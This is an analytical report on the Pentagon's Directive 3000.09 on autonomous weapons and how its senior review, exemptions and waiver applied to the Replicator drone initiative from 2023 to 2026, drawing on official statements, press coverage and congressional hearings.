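# DoD Directive 3000.09 and the Replicator drone initiative: how the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy was applied, 2023–2026

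## What the 2023 directive requires before an autonomous weapon is built or fielded

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the US military's policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed it in January 2023. That August, she announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Any Replicator weapon able to pick its own targets would have to comply with the directive.

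The directive replaced a November 2012 version. It applies to the whole department, including the military services and combatant commands, and remained in force throughout Replicator's two years. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The definitions are based mainly on who picks the target and much less on how advanced the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes.

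The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets a person stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it still counts as autonomous because it does not need permission to fire.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups," that an operator has selected. The system can still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, decide when to fire and steer itself to impact. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous, provided crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are within the seeker's view.

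Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can therefore depend on what qualifies as a specific target group. The directive's glossary gives examples, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular formation of tanks. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a type, such as one model of tank. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, called this definition the most significant clarification in the new text. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a commander who sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

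### Human judgment and the "human in the loop"

All these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, an arrangement known as a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often interpret this wording that way. Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" was intentionally left out of the directive. Horowitz directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which rewrote the directive.

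Human judgment can come before the moment of attack. Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile for use where radio links do not work. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then searches for a target with image-recognition software and cannot be called back. Horowitz considers the requirement met because accountable people decided to use force and to use that weapon. The Congressional Research Service reads the phrase the same way: people must decide how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, but need not control it manually. It also quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons and between functions of the same weapon.

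The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that fit the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or get further input from an operator. Scharre takes this to rule out autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

### The senior review

An autonomous weapon that meets none of the directive's exemptions needs approval from three officials before it is built and again before it is fielded. Any one of them can stop a program by withholding approval. These reviews are in addition to the testing and legal checks that other weapons go through.

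| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before "Milestone B," the start of formal development in a major program; in other programs, the stage that follows the preliminary design review | Before the weapon becomes available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments |
| Approvers | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
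| Human judgment | The design allows for it in the way the military plans to use the weapon | Demonstrations show that the equipment, doctrine and training allow for it, and for lawful use |
| Control of attacks | The design limits attacks in time and area; design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Trained operators understand the system, can see its status and can switch functions on and off |
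| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| AI, if any | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethical principles | Use of the AI will be consistent with those principles |
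| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The first round of review covers designs and plans, and the second covers mostly evidence. The directive's glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, so neither round requires a weapon that never fails.

Opinions differ on how demanding the review is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, called it "incredibly rigorous." Horowitz calls it a simple checklist based on existing rules. The items in the table mostly restate requirements that any weapon should satisfy, but the review also requires three of the department's most senior officials to personally accept the answers.

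Research, experiments and prototyping need no senior review, because the first round of review is required only when formal development begins. The definition of fielding matters more for a program on a short schedule, because it covers any weapon put into operational use through any acquisition route, including prototyping.

A military service that wants approval sends its request to the Under Secretary for Policy. The directive also created the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, with members from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The group supports the senior officials during a review but does not make decisions. Horowitz told reporters that its job was to gather the information that senior leaders would need, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon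 systems*. A service may also choose to ask the group whether a weapon needs a review and what problems might come up.

### Exemptions, modifications and the waiver

Four classes of weapon skip the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with personnel, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people.
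3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only materiel targets.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is the loosest. Scharre observed that, unlike the exemptions for defending bases and crewed platforms, it isn't limited to local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that a great deal depended on the word "defending." Kallenborn read the exemption as allowing a robot dog that carries supplies to protect itself with an autonomous cannon, and to fight enemy tanks with it, without senior approval.

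Approval does not last through every change to a weapon. A modified version needs a new review, before development and again before fielding, if any of five things differs substantially enough to fall outside the earlier approval:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operating environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures expected from an adversary

The directive does not define "substantially." Presumably, a bug fix would not require a new review, but one would be needed if a drone approved for use against ships at sea were retrained to find trucks in a city.

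Finally, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need," a phrase the directive does not define. Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver. In 2023 the Deputy Secretary was Hicks, who had also announced Replicator. A waiver removes only the review and its checklist. Other parts of the directive still require that the weapon be tested and designed for human judgment, and that the services conduct their own legal reviews.

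### What "complies with 3000.09" can mean

A weapon or other military system can be consistent with the directive in four ways:

- It is outside the directive's scope. Unarmed platforms are, so a surveillance drone needs no review however autonomous it is. So are cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand.
- It belongs to one of the exempt classes.
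- The senior officials have reviewed and approved it, or an earlier approval covers it.
- The Deputy Secretary has waived its review.

An official can truthfully say that a weapon complies with 3000.09 even if no senior official has reviewed it. The same is true of a prototype that has not yet reached formal development. In 2019, more than six years after the policy took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review.

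Outsiders cannot easily tell these cases apart because the directive does not require officials to publish exemptions, approvals or waivers. It calls for them to document a decision that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Congress has since passed laws that require reports to its committees.

### A hypothetical drone

Suppose a company offers the Army a small drone that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it hits. This drone and its three versions below are hypothetical. The directive's flow chart uses four questions to determine whether a weapon needs senior review. Is the drone covered by an earlier approval or limited to semi-autonomous use? Is it supervised by an operator and used against materiel to defend crewed platforms or installations? Is it used in the same way to defend uncrewed vehicles? Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic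 force against materiel? The drone goes through the ordinary acquisition process if any answer is yes, and to senior review if all four are no.

**(a) The operator picks the target.** A soldier sees a truck on the drone's camera, marks it and orders the attack. The drone follows the truck and hits it, even if the radio link drops. This use is semi-autonomous, so the answer to the flow chart's first question is yes and the drone needs no senior review. Officials should still record why the drone is exempt, and the Army must still test it and complete a legal review.

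The exemption holds only if the drone has no autonomous mode. That condition can be hard to apply because some drones are able to attack without an operator, but procedure prevents them from doing so. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although an operator makes the final decision to attack. The directive refers to how a weapon is "intended to function," which leaves room to argue that an unused ability is not a mode.

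**(b) The drone chooses among vehicles.** The soldier now draws a box on a map and orders the drone to destroy any enemy armored vehicle inside it. "Any armored vehicle" is a class of targets, so the drone itself selects which vehicle to attack, which makes it an autonomous weapon. No earlier approval covers it. Neither defensive exemption applies because the drone seeks out targets to attack, and its explosive charge rules out the non-lethal exemption. It therefore needs approval before formal development and again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver. Adding an abort button would not change this, because operator supervision exempts only defensive weapons. If the soldier had instead selected one particular column of vehicles and let the drone choose among them, the use would again be semi-autonomous.

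**(c) A software update adds the choice later.** The Army has bought thousands of version (a) drones, none of which needed a senior review. A year later, the company releases an update that lets them do what version (b) does. The airframe and the explosive are the same, but the directive treats the update as a modification that turns a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. The four answers are again no, and the updated drone needs a senior review. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) stresses that the rule applies even to weapons that have been in service for years. Commanders in the field also may not switch on such a function without approval.

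For software, it is hard to tell when the review before formal development should happen. The directive ties formal development to program milestones and design reviews, and a quick update may have neither. The review before fielding is easier to apply because it depends only on the new version going into operational use.

### What changed from 2012

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already included two rounds of approval, a waiver and the phrase about appropriate human judgment. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs all had to approve a weapon in both rounds. The department split the acquisition post in two in 2018, and the 2023 directive made each of the two new under secretaries an approver in one round. It also gave the Chairman's role to the Vice Chairman.

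Much of the new text explains how to carry out a review that the old text simply required. Scharre wrote that under the 2012 version, it was unclear how a program should start the process or whom to ask whether it needed to, and that the acquisition system had no formal step for it. The 2023 version addresses these problems with a working group, a flow chart, a contact address for requests and a requirement to document exemptions.

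The 2023 revision made some rules stricter and others looser. It added the geographic limit on attacks, the check on risks to non-targets, the AI principles and the list of changes that trigger a new review. But testing, which once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. The revision also expanded the exemptions for defensive weapons. It changed "and" to "or" in the list of the three approving officials who can request a waiver, so in theory one can now request it without the others. It also dropped an exception that kept the legal review from being waived.

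The 2023 directive also dropped a 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to start selecting targets on their own if they lost communications. A drone designed to select its own targets after losing its link would now seem to have an autonomous mode, and so to need a review.

### Objections and the official account

Human Rights Watch, in an analysis with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called the new directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. It objected in part to the waiver, calling it a loophole carried over from 2012. If anything, the revision widened that loophole by making a waiver easier to request and removing the exception that had kept legal review from being waived.

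Another objection was that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is, or who decides. That is correct, and the vagueness is deliberate, because the US government holds that no single level suits every weapon. A standard this flexible gives outsiders little basis for saying that a particular weapon has failed it. Human Rights Watch would prefer a ban on weapons that operate without "meaningful human control" and on autonomous weapons that target people. It also criticized the removal of the word "control" from several passages. At a briefing for civil society groups on January 30, 2023, a defense official said the change was for technical accuracy, because the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment.

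Other readers thought the revision would speed up the development of these weapons. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it was meant to "give a green light to commanders and project managers," who would now know what they had to satisfy. Scharre likewise said it put in place the mechanics for carrying out reviews. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* also warned that the directive could facilitate the development of such weapons.

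Horowitz told reporters on the day of the revision's release that it was "not a major policy change" and left the approval requirements as they were, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. The department had to reissue, update or cancel the directive after ten years, and it used the occasion to clear up confusion, some of it internal. Kahn reports that some department leaders had treated the old review as a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all.

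These accounts are mostly compatible, because a clearer procedure is also easier to get through. But the wider exemptions are more than a "clarification." Under the 2023 directive, the Navy does not need senior approval to put a supervised autonomous gun on an uncrewed boat for the boat's own defense, as long as the gun selects only materiel targets. The 2012 directive would have required that approval.

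## What officials said about Replicator and the directive, August 2023 to March 2024

### The launch

Hicks announced Replicator on August 28, 2023, at a defense industry conference in Washington, and gave a more detailed speech on September 6 at a conference run by the trade publication Defense News. The goal was to field attritable autonomous systems "at a scale of multiple thousands" in several domains within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. Attritable systems are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. According to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), Hicks planned to speed up existing programs without asking for new money in fiscal 2024.

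Replicator's aim was to offset China's greater numbers. In *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) quotes Hicks as calling mass China's biggest advantage: "More ships. More missiles. More people."

Hicks had not yet chosen any systems. She and her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, write in *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), their history of the initiative, that they kept the plan within a small group so that nobody in the department could delay or weaken it. The group had concluded that enough promising programs already existed, but it left the military services to nominate them. The front offices of two of the officials who approve weapons under the directive, the Under Secretaries for Research and Engineering and for Acquisition and Sustainment, received the final speech only the evening before, though Hicks's team had already talked to some of their advisers.

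In those first weeks, nobody could have said which Replicator systems would need senior review, because that depends on what a particular weapon does and how the military plans to use it.

### What Hicks promised

Hicks promised that the department would act responsibly and follow its policy, but in the published accounts of the two speeches she did not say that any Replicator system would go through senior review.

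In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said the department would develop the systems in line with its ethical and responsible approach to AI and autonomy, according to ExecutiveGov's *Kathleen Hicks*. In September she said, "Our policy for autonomy and weapons systems is clear and well-established," and added, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop," as quoted in The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense*.

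That sentence is consistent with every way of complying with the directive. Someone would be responsible for using a weapon whether senior officials had approved it, it was exempt from review, or Hicks had waived the review.

Hicks also said that "ADA2," her abbreviation for all-domain attritable autonomy, and weapons "are not synonymous," because such systems had many uses "beyond delivering weapons effects." A letter from the advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) contains the fullest version of this answer.

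The answer was accurate. Hicks's examples that day included solar-powered sensor pods at sea and ground vehicles that carry supplies or scout ahead of troops. The directive does not cover unarmed systems like these. But Klare reports that Hicks also said other Replicator systems would carry weapons. Whether those needed senior review depended mainly on whether they would choose their own targets, which Hicks left open.

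Some press coverage assumed too early that all of Replicator's systems would be autonomous weapons. On launch day, *DOD reveals new initiative to rapidly mass-produce autonomous weapon systems* (Bertuca, 2023) described the whole initiative with "autonomous weapon systems," the directive's term for weapons that select their own targets. Hicks's statement of the goal referred only to "autonomous systems."

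She also cited the military's decades of experience putting autonomy into weapons, naming the Navy's Aegis destroyers and the Phalanx gun, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. Both defend against incoming missiles and aircraft, and the directive exempts supervised defenses of that kind. Decades of running Phalanx are therefore weak evidence that the department knew how to review and field a cheap drone that searched enemy territory for targets.

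On November 21 Hicks told reporters that she would choose the first Replicator systems within about three weeks, but that the department might not announce them. Most of the questions on Replicator were about its timing, money and technology. Nobody asked about the directive and Hicks did not bring it up, according to the transcript from the Defense Writers Group (2023).

### How many weapons had gone through review

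The department said less about senior reviews after it reissued the directive than it had before. The public record up to the end of 2023 consists of a few short answers:

- **March 2019:** A Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review."
- **January 30, 2023:** At the briefing for civil society groups, someone asked whether any weapon had been reviewed under the 2012 directive. An official replied that the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons should be reviewed, but that he could not comment on individual ones, Human Rights Watch (2023) reports.
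- **Summer 2023:** Horowitz told DefenseScoop that there were "lots of conversations" about different systems, and also declined to discuss any particular weapon.
- **August 2023:** A senior official who worked on autonomy and AI told the same outlet, "We have started that [3000.09] process." The official was unsure how much more to say "because it's not unclassified."
- **September 2023:** A spokesperson wrote that the department was always evaluating potential systems to see what reviews they required. The spokesperson would not comment on the process for any particular weapon.
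- **October 2023:** DefenseScoop asked again whether the department had assessed any autonomous weapons, and whether refusing to comment was official policy. The spokesperson had nothing to add.
- **November 2023:** The Associated Press could not establish whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment. A spokeswoman "would not say," according to the story as Newsday carried it.

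The New York Times did not obtain a number either, and its article *As A.I.-Controlled Killer Drones Become Reality, Nations Debate Limits* (Lipton, 2023) did not say whether top officials had approved any autonomous weapons. Air Force generals told Lipton that a person would have to approve lethal action, at least at first. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, expected machines would eventually need the power to take lethal action on their own. In February 2024, DefenseScoop's *DIU consults Pentagon policy shop to move Replicator technology at ‘responsible speed’* noted that officials had still not named any weapon that had been or would be subject to the process.

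Only the 2019 answer supports a number, and it means that no weapon had been *required* to go through review, which is a narrower claim than "no reviews." Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) offers two explanations: no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or the Deputy Secretary had waived the review for any that did. Another possibility is that the relevant weapons were still experiments, which need no review.

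In the answers above, no official said that no requests had been submitted or that none had been approved. Those claims would differ from what officials did say and from each other. A service can ask for advice or approval and then drop the project, and "none approved" would be true even if requests were pending or senior officials had refused them.

The August 2023 remark is the best evidence that something was under way, but "that process" could mean a formal request to the senior officials or only early talks with the working group. The official, as quoted, also did not mention Replicator, and Hicks had not yet chosen its systems.

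The refusals to comment are consistent with any number, including zero. DefenseScoop reports that the department gave no explicit reason for refusing, and a total would not identify a weapon. The department had been willing to give a total in 2019, when it was apparently zero. Perhaps officials feared that China would infer from a change from zero to one that an American autonomous weapon was close to use, but this is a guess. Secrecy about Replicator cannot have been the original reason, since the refusals began seven months before Hicks announced it.

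Replicator added its own secrecy. Hicks and Sherman write that they wanted China to know the initiative's general intent and timetable but not its details, and that they decided never to make some details public. They briefed Congress in classified sessions. Keeping details from China is a reasonable argument for not naming drones, but a less persuasive one for not saying whether the department's own review applied to any of them.

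### Reviewing weapons while building them

Aditi Kumar gave the most detailed public account of how Replicator's staff planned to apply the directive. Kumar was a deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that coordinated the initiative, and spoke at its conference in California in February 2024. The staff would do several things at once, DefenseScoop reports:

- find existing systems that the department could quickly buy in large numbers
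- help Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct US forces in a war with China, to refine its plans for using them
- build any autonomy or command links that those plans assumed
- if the directive applied, bring in the Pentagon's policy office and "accelerate that review process"
- test the systems in exercises, then return to the planners and, if necessary, the policy office

Kumar said DIU was already working closely with the policy office on Replicator's weapons. She also correctly described the directive as requiring human judgment rather than a human in the loop.

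By Hicks and Sherman's account, the Pentagon can take one to two years to validate military needs and choose systems to meet them when it does these steps in sequence. Replicator's staff did both in about three months. Hicks later said that this approach was not "concurrency," the practice of building fighter jets before their design is finished. In her example, officials confirmed a requirement together on a secure call instead of passing a memo from office to office.

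Early contact with the policy office could also make a weapon safer, because adding a way to abort an attack or narrowing the search area is relatively easy while engineers are still working on the design. The directive allows research and prototyping before any review, so nothing Kumar described breaks its rules.

Hicks's example, however, is about saving time on paperwork. The review before fielding also depends on test evidence, which officials cannot produce by holding a call.

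The greater risk is that the review comes after the department has committed itself. The directive puts the first review before formal development, when a weapon is relatively easy to stop. Under Kumar's plan, the staff could choose a drone first and discover later that the plans for using it required more autonomy. By the time Kumar spoke, Hicks had already approved a first group of systems, and the department sent Congress a classified spending plan for them that same month. If one of those systems later needed a review, contracts, war plans and a public deadline might already depend on it, making it much harder for the reviewers to reject.

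Autonomy was also likely to be added late because so much of it is software. Hicks told the Defense Writers Group that the vehicle was largely a "bus" for the technology it carried, and that software improves much faster than hardware. A program that relied on frequent updates might therefore need several reviews or, more likely, a clear standard for which updates were substantial enough to require one.

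Jane Pinelis, formerly the Pentagon's chief of AI assurance, said in the Associated Press story that the department still assumed it had time to test AI rigorously. She said "somebody is going to be forced to make a decision" if the department had to act before it was ready.

Other speakers at the DIU conference seemed aware of these problems. Martin Lindsey, the science and technology adviser at Indo-Pacific Command, said that officials had to work out "from the beginning" how policies on autonomy fit with Replicator, and that this might lead them to revisit what they were comfortable with in the rules of engagement. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the nominee to lead the command, said that offensive operations demand more accountability than defensive ones. The directive's exemptions make a similar distinction. None of the three speakers, as quoted, said whether any Replicator system had triggered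 the directive.

### Officials with two roles

Three people central to Replicator also had important roles under the directive.

| | Role under the directive | Role in Replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Kathleen Hicks, Deputy Secretary of Defense | Signed it and could waive the senior review | Announced the initiative, co-chaired its steering group and approved its systems |
| Admiral Christopher Grady, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | One of three approvers in each round of review; could request a waiver | Co-chaired the steering group |
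| Michael Horowitz, a senior policy official | Led the office that rewrote it | Advised on whether the goal was feasible |

Hicks and Sherman call Horowitz's advice on feasibility "especially influential." They note that he had been writing for years about the value of large numbers of precise, cheap weapons, and that Replicator could advance a change he had long argued for. He was not one of the officials who approve weapons, but his office was close to the process. The host of CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024) noted that by January 2024 Horowitz held a new post that combined two offices. The post covered force development and emerging capabilities, joining advice on what forces the military needed with policy on autonomous weapons.

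Some of this overlap was unavoidable. The Deputy Secretary runs the department day to day, and the Vice Chairman has a leading role in deciding what equipment the military needs, so any large weapons initiative would probably involve both. The department had not published a review of any Replicator weapon, so any judgment about whether the overlap helped or harmed compliance is an inference.

It arguably helped that the people who knew the directive best were involved before Hicks settled on a goal, because they could say in advance which designs would need approval. Hicks and Grady also had the authority to make a military service fix any problems the reviewers found. Hicks and Sherman described a Pentagon in which many offices could block a program but none could ensure its success by approving it. Leaders who understood the review could plan for it and keep it from becoming another cause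 of delay or something program offices tried to avoid.

The objection is that Grady might have had to judge a weapon for an initiative he helped to lead, with a public deadline approaching. A senior review is meant to hold up a weapon that isn't ready, but Hicks and Grady presented themselves as people who cleared obstacles. Hicks told the Defense Writers Group that the two of them could look across programs and say, "take that barrier away," though she was talking about problems with manufacturing, software design and requirements, not about the directive.

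This worry is more serious for waivers than for approvals. Grady could not approve a weapon alone, because each round also needed the approval of two under secretaries, who ranked below Hicks but did not lead Replicator. Grady could have requested a waiver and Hicks could have granted it without the under secretaries' agreement, so Replicator's two leaders could have set aside the review of a Replicator weapon. None of the officials quoted above said whether this had happened.

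### The Public Citizen letter

On March 26, 2024, Public Citizen and 13 other organizations wrote to Hicks and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. The signatories included Win Without War, the United Church of Christ and the American Friends Service Committee. They asked the department to oppose autonomous weapons altogether, or at least to make clear that Replicator would not use them.

The letter quoted Hicks's "not synonymous" answer and objected that "this is no place for strategic ambiguity." It argued that AI-controlled weapons would face situations in battle that nobody had programmed them for, and that swarms would be even less predictable because the drones would interact. It also warned that uncertainty about the US position could encourage an arms race.

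The groups had identified what was missing from Hicks's answer, but they were asking for more than the directive requires, since it does not ban any type of weapon. The department could have replied, without identifying any system, that every Replicator weapon able to choose its own targets would go through senior review unless exempt. That would not have satisfied the signatories, but it would have given them more information than Hicks did.

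The Pentagon declined to reply, according to *Deadly and Imminent*, a later Public Citizen report on Replicator. By then the group believed that "all signs" pointed to the initiative developing "killer robots." Its evidence was weaker than that claim, and included a speech in which Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, said that society needed people like him who lose no sleep over "making tools of violence." His remark doesn't show whether a person or a drone would choose the target.

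## Which systems were chosen and what Congress was told, December 2023 to December 2025

### Two rounds of selection

Hicks and Grady began choosing systems in late September 2023, at the first meeting of the steering group they co-chaired. Hicks and Sherman, writing as participants, recall in their history that some service leaders wanted more market research first, and that one asked for a definition of "attritable" that would not conflict with the service's other plans. Over the next three months the services nominated systems, while staff at DIU and elsewhere matched them to the needs of combatant commands and checked how many the manufacturers could build.

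Hicks approved the first group, or tranche, shortly before Christmas 2023. The Department of Defense announced part of it on May 6, 2024, in *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024). The department listed uncrewed surface vessels, uncrewed aircraft and defenses against drones, but named only one product, AeroVironment's Switchblade 600. This is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle while it waits for a target and destroys itself when it hits. Some of the maritime and counter-drone systems remained classified.

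The Switchblade 600 probably made up most of Replicator. Doug Bush, the Army's acquisition chief, said that his service had proposed three systems and that the one Hicks picked would likely be the biggest participant by quantity, Breaking Defense (2024) reported. A congressional aide later said the Pentagon planned to deliver 2,500 to 3,000 systems, more than half of them Switchblade 600s, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*.

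Hicks approved a second tranche in the summer of 2024 and announced part of it on November 13. The tranche included some systems she had held back the previous December for more work, but most were new. This time the services and commands that proposed a system had to pay for it themselves, unless it was software for linking drones. The announcement, *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous Capabilities* (2024), named four products and mentioned classified maritime systems and cheap long-range strike weapons. By then more than 30 companies had Replicator contracts, and the department had named six of them in its two announcements.

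### How the systems choose their targets

The department did not explain in either announcement how any system selects targets or whether senior officials had reviewed it, though its descriptions of the systems offer a little information on these questions.

| System | Announced purpose | What this settles about senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 (AeroVironment) | Loitering munition | It is a weapon, so the directive applies. Whether it needs review depends on who selects the target |
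| Altius-600 (Anduril) | Loitering munition for the Marine Corps | The same |
| Ghost-X (Anduril) and C-100 (Performance Drone Works) | Reconnaissance, surveillance and finding targets for Army companies, with interchangeable payloads | They need no review while unarmed. Adding a weapon would bring them under the directive |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle (four competing makers) | Air Force prototypes for trying out components and ways of using weapons, with some designs to enter mass production | Prototypes need no review. A fielded version might |
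| Surface vessels and the classified systems | Little beyond the category | Nothing |
| Teaming software | Coordinating hundreds or thousands of uncrewed systems, even under jamming | It depends on whether the software only assigns targets that people have selected |

The two loitering munitions matter most, and the public evidence on them is thin. AeroVironment's *AV's Switchblade 600 Selected for Tranche 1* (2024) advertised "attritable autonomy at scale," but a drone can be autonomous in the everyday sense and still be semi-autonomous under the directive. Just Security describes what the Altius can do alone but does not establish whether the military bought it with that ability switched on. The department's silence is not evidence that either weapon went through review or should have.

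The teaming software could be the harder case. Suppose an operator marks ten missile launchers and the software decides which drone attacks which launcher. The operator has selected every target, so the drones are still semi-autonomous. But if one drone finds an eleventh launcher and the software sends another drone to destroy it, nobody has selected that target, and drones that needed no review when the Army bought them would now need one. The department said the software would help Replicator systems "operate and collaborate autonomously," which fits both situations.

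### Why so little was public

Officials used part of the nearly five months between the first approval and the first announcement to write a security classification guide, which sets out what employees and contractors may disclose. The guide took longer than planned because DIU, which brings in commercial technology that is normally unclassified, had never had the authority to classify information. Hicks and Sherman write that they should have foreseen this. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which had that authority, coordinated an interim guide and issued it in spring 2024.

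Officials also checked each company's cybersecurity before confirming that it was part of Replicator, because they expected foreign hackers to target any company they named. Chinese state television broadcast a program on Replicator within days of the launch, with a hologram of Hicks standing beside the presenter.

People inside the department also disagreed about how much to withhold. DIU wanted to name more systems than Hicks eventually did, because publicity would reassure the companies and investors it dealt with. Hicks and Sherman concede that giving an overall cost earlier might have prevented some of the criticism. Their explanation covers product names, technical details, budgets and war plans, but not the directive or its senior review.

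### What legislators and companies complained about

Rep. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military cyber and innovation policy, publicly invited Hicks to testify about Replicator soon after the launch. When the subcommittee met on October 19, 2023, it heard from three outside experts instead. According to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024), Gallagher complained that two months had passed without any details. He wanted the initiative to succeed but feared it would take money from long-range missiles. Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, credited the hearing with prompting the department to brief Congress and joined Gallagher in asking for Hicks to appear.

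No member asked about senior review. The directive came up once, when Rep. Christopher Deluzio asked about technology companies whose ethics codes bar military work. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute added that the department's new rules on autonomous weapons would require working out complicated command arrangements for Replicator, so that commanders and operators could decide whether to use a system lethally. He expected this to require software work even after the systems were fielded. Deluzio then moved on to intellectual property.

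Scharre, who had led the drafting of the 2012 directive, testified at the same hearing, and nobody asked him about it either. In his written testimony, *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023), he identified the obstacles as cost, speed and bureaucracy.

Rep. Richard McCormick came closest to the issues a review would cover when he asked, in written questions after the hearing, whether the department could test thousands of drones for safety within two years. Clark thought it could if it relied heavily on simulation, but said testing might be the biggest challenge because troops would keep changing how they used the drones. William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute answered, "Plain and simple the answer is no." He meant the department's usual kind of testing, and proposed sending basic versions to troops and improving them based on experience.

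Greenwalt's proposal would be hard to reconcile with the directive when a weapon needs senior review, because that weapon must undergo realistic testing before it is fielded. Without a waiver, troops could try out a basic version only in exercises.

Companies complained mainly about money. In December 2023 Hicks met technology executives privately in California, and several then talked to Politico. One said in Berg's *'Disorganized and confusing'* (2023) that nobody would build $100 million factories without orders. Executives also objected that they had no way to apply. Rep. Ken Calvert, who chaired the House subcommittee on defense spending, wanted the department to define Replicator more precisely and attach funding to it. Gallagher was more confident after a classified briefing from Hicks, but still worried about missiles.

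None of the complaints in Politico's story concerned the directive. Two days later, C4ISRNET's *Replicator* (2023) described the initiative as a series of bets that the Pentagon could buy thousands of drones quickly, that American companies could build them, that drones were the right answer to China, and that the department could then repeat the process for something else. The article did not list the weapons' ability to pass a review for autonomy among those bets.

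The critics had some reason to put funding first, since without it there would be no weapons to review. Their complaints about clarity soon became outdated, because Hicks approved the first tranche the same week Politico's story appeared and the department published a budget three months later. An answer about senior review would have stayed useful for longer, but few people who could have publicly demanded one did.

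### What Congress received in private

Congress got much more information than the public did. DIU officials gave "several dozens" of briefings on Replicator to committees, members and their staff, according to Hicks and Sherman. Congress then received the classified spending plan for the first tranche in February 2024, along with a request to move money from programs that were underspending.

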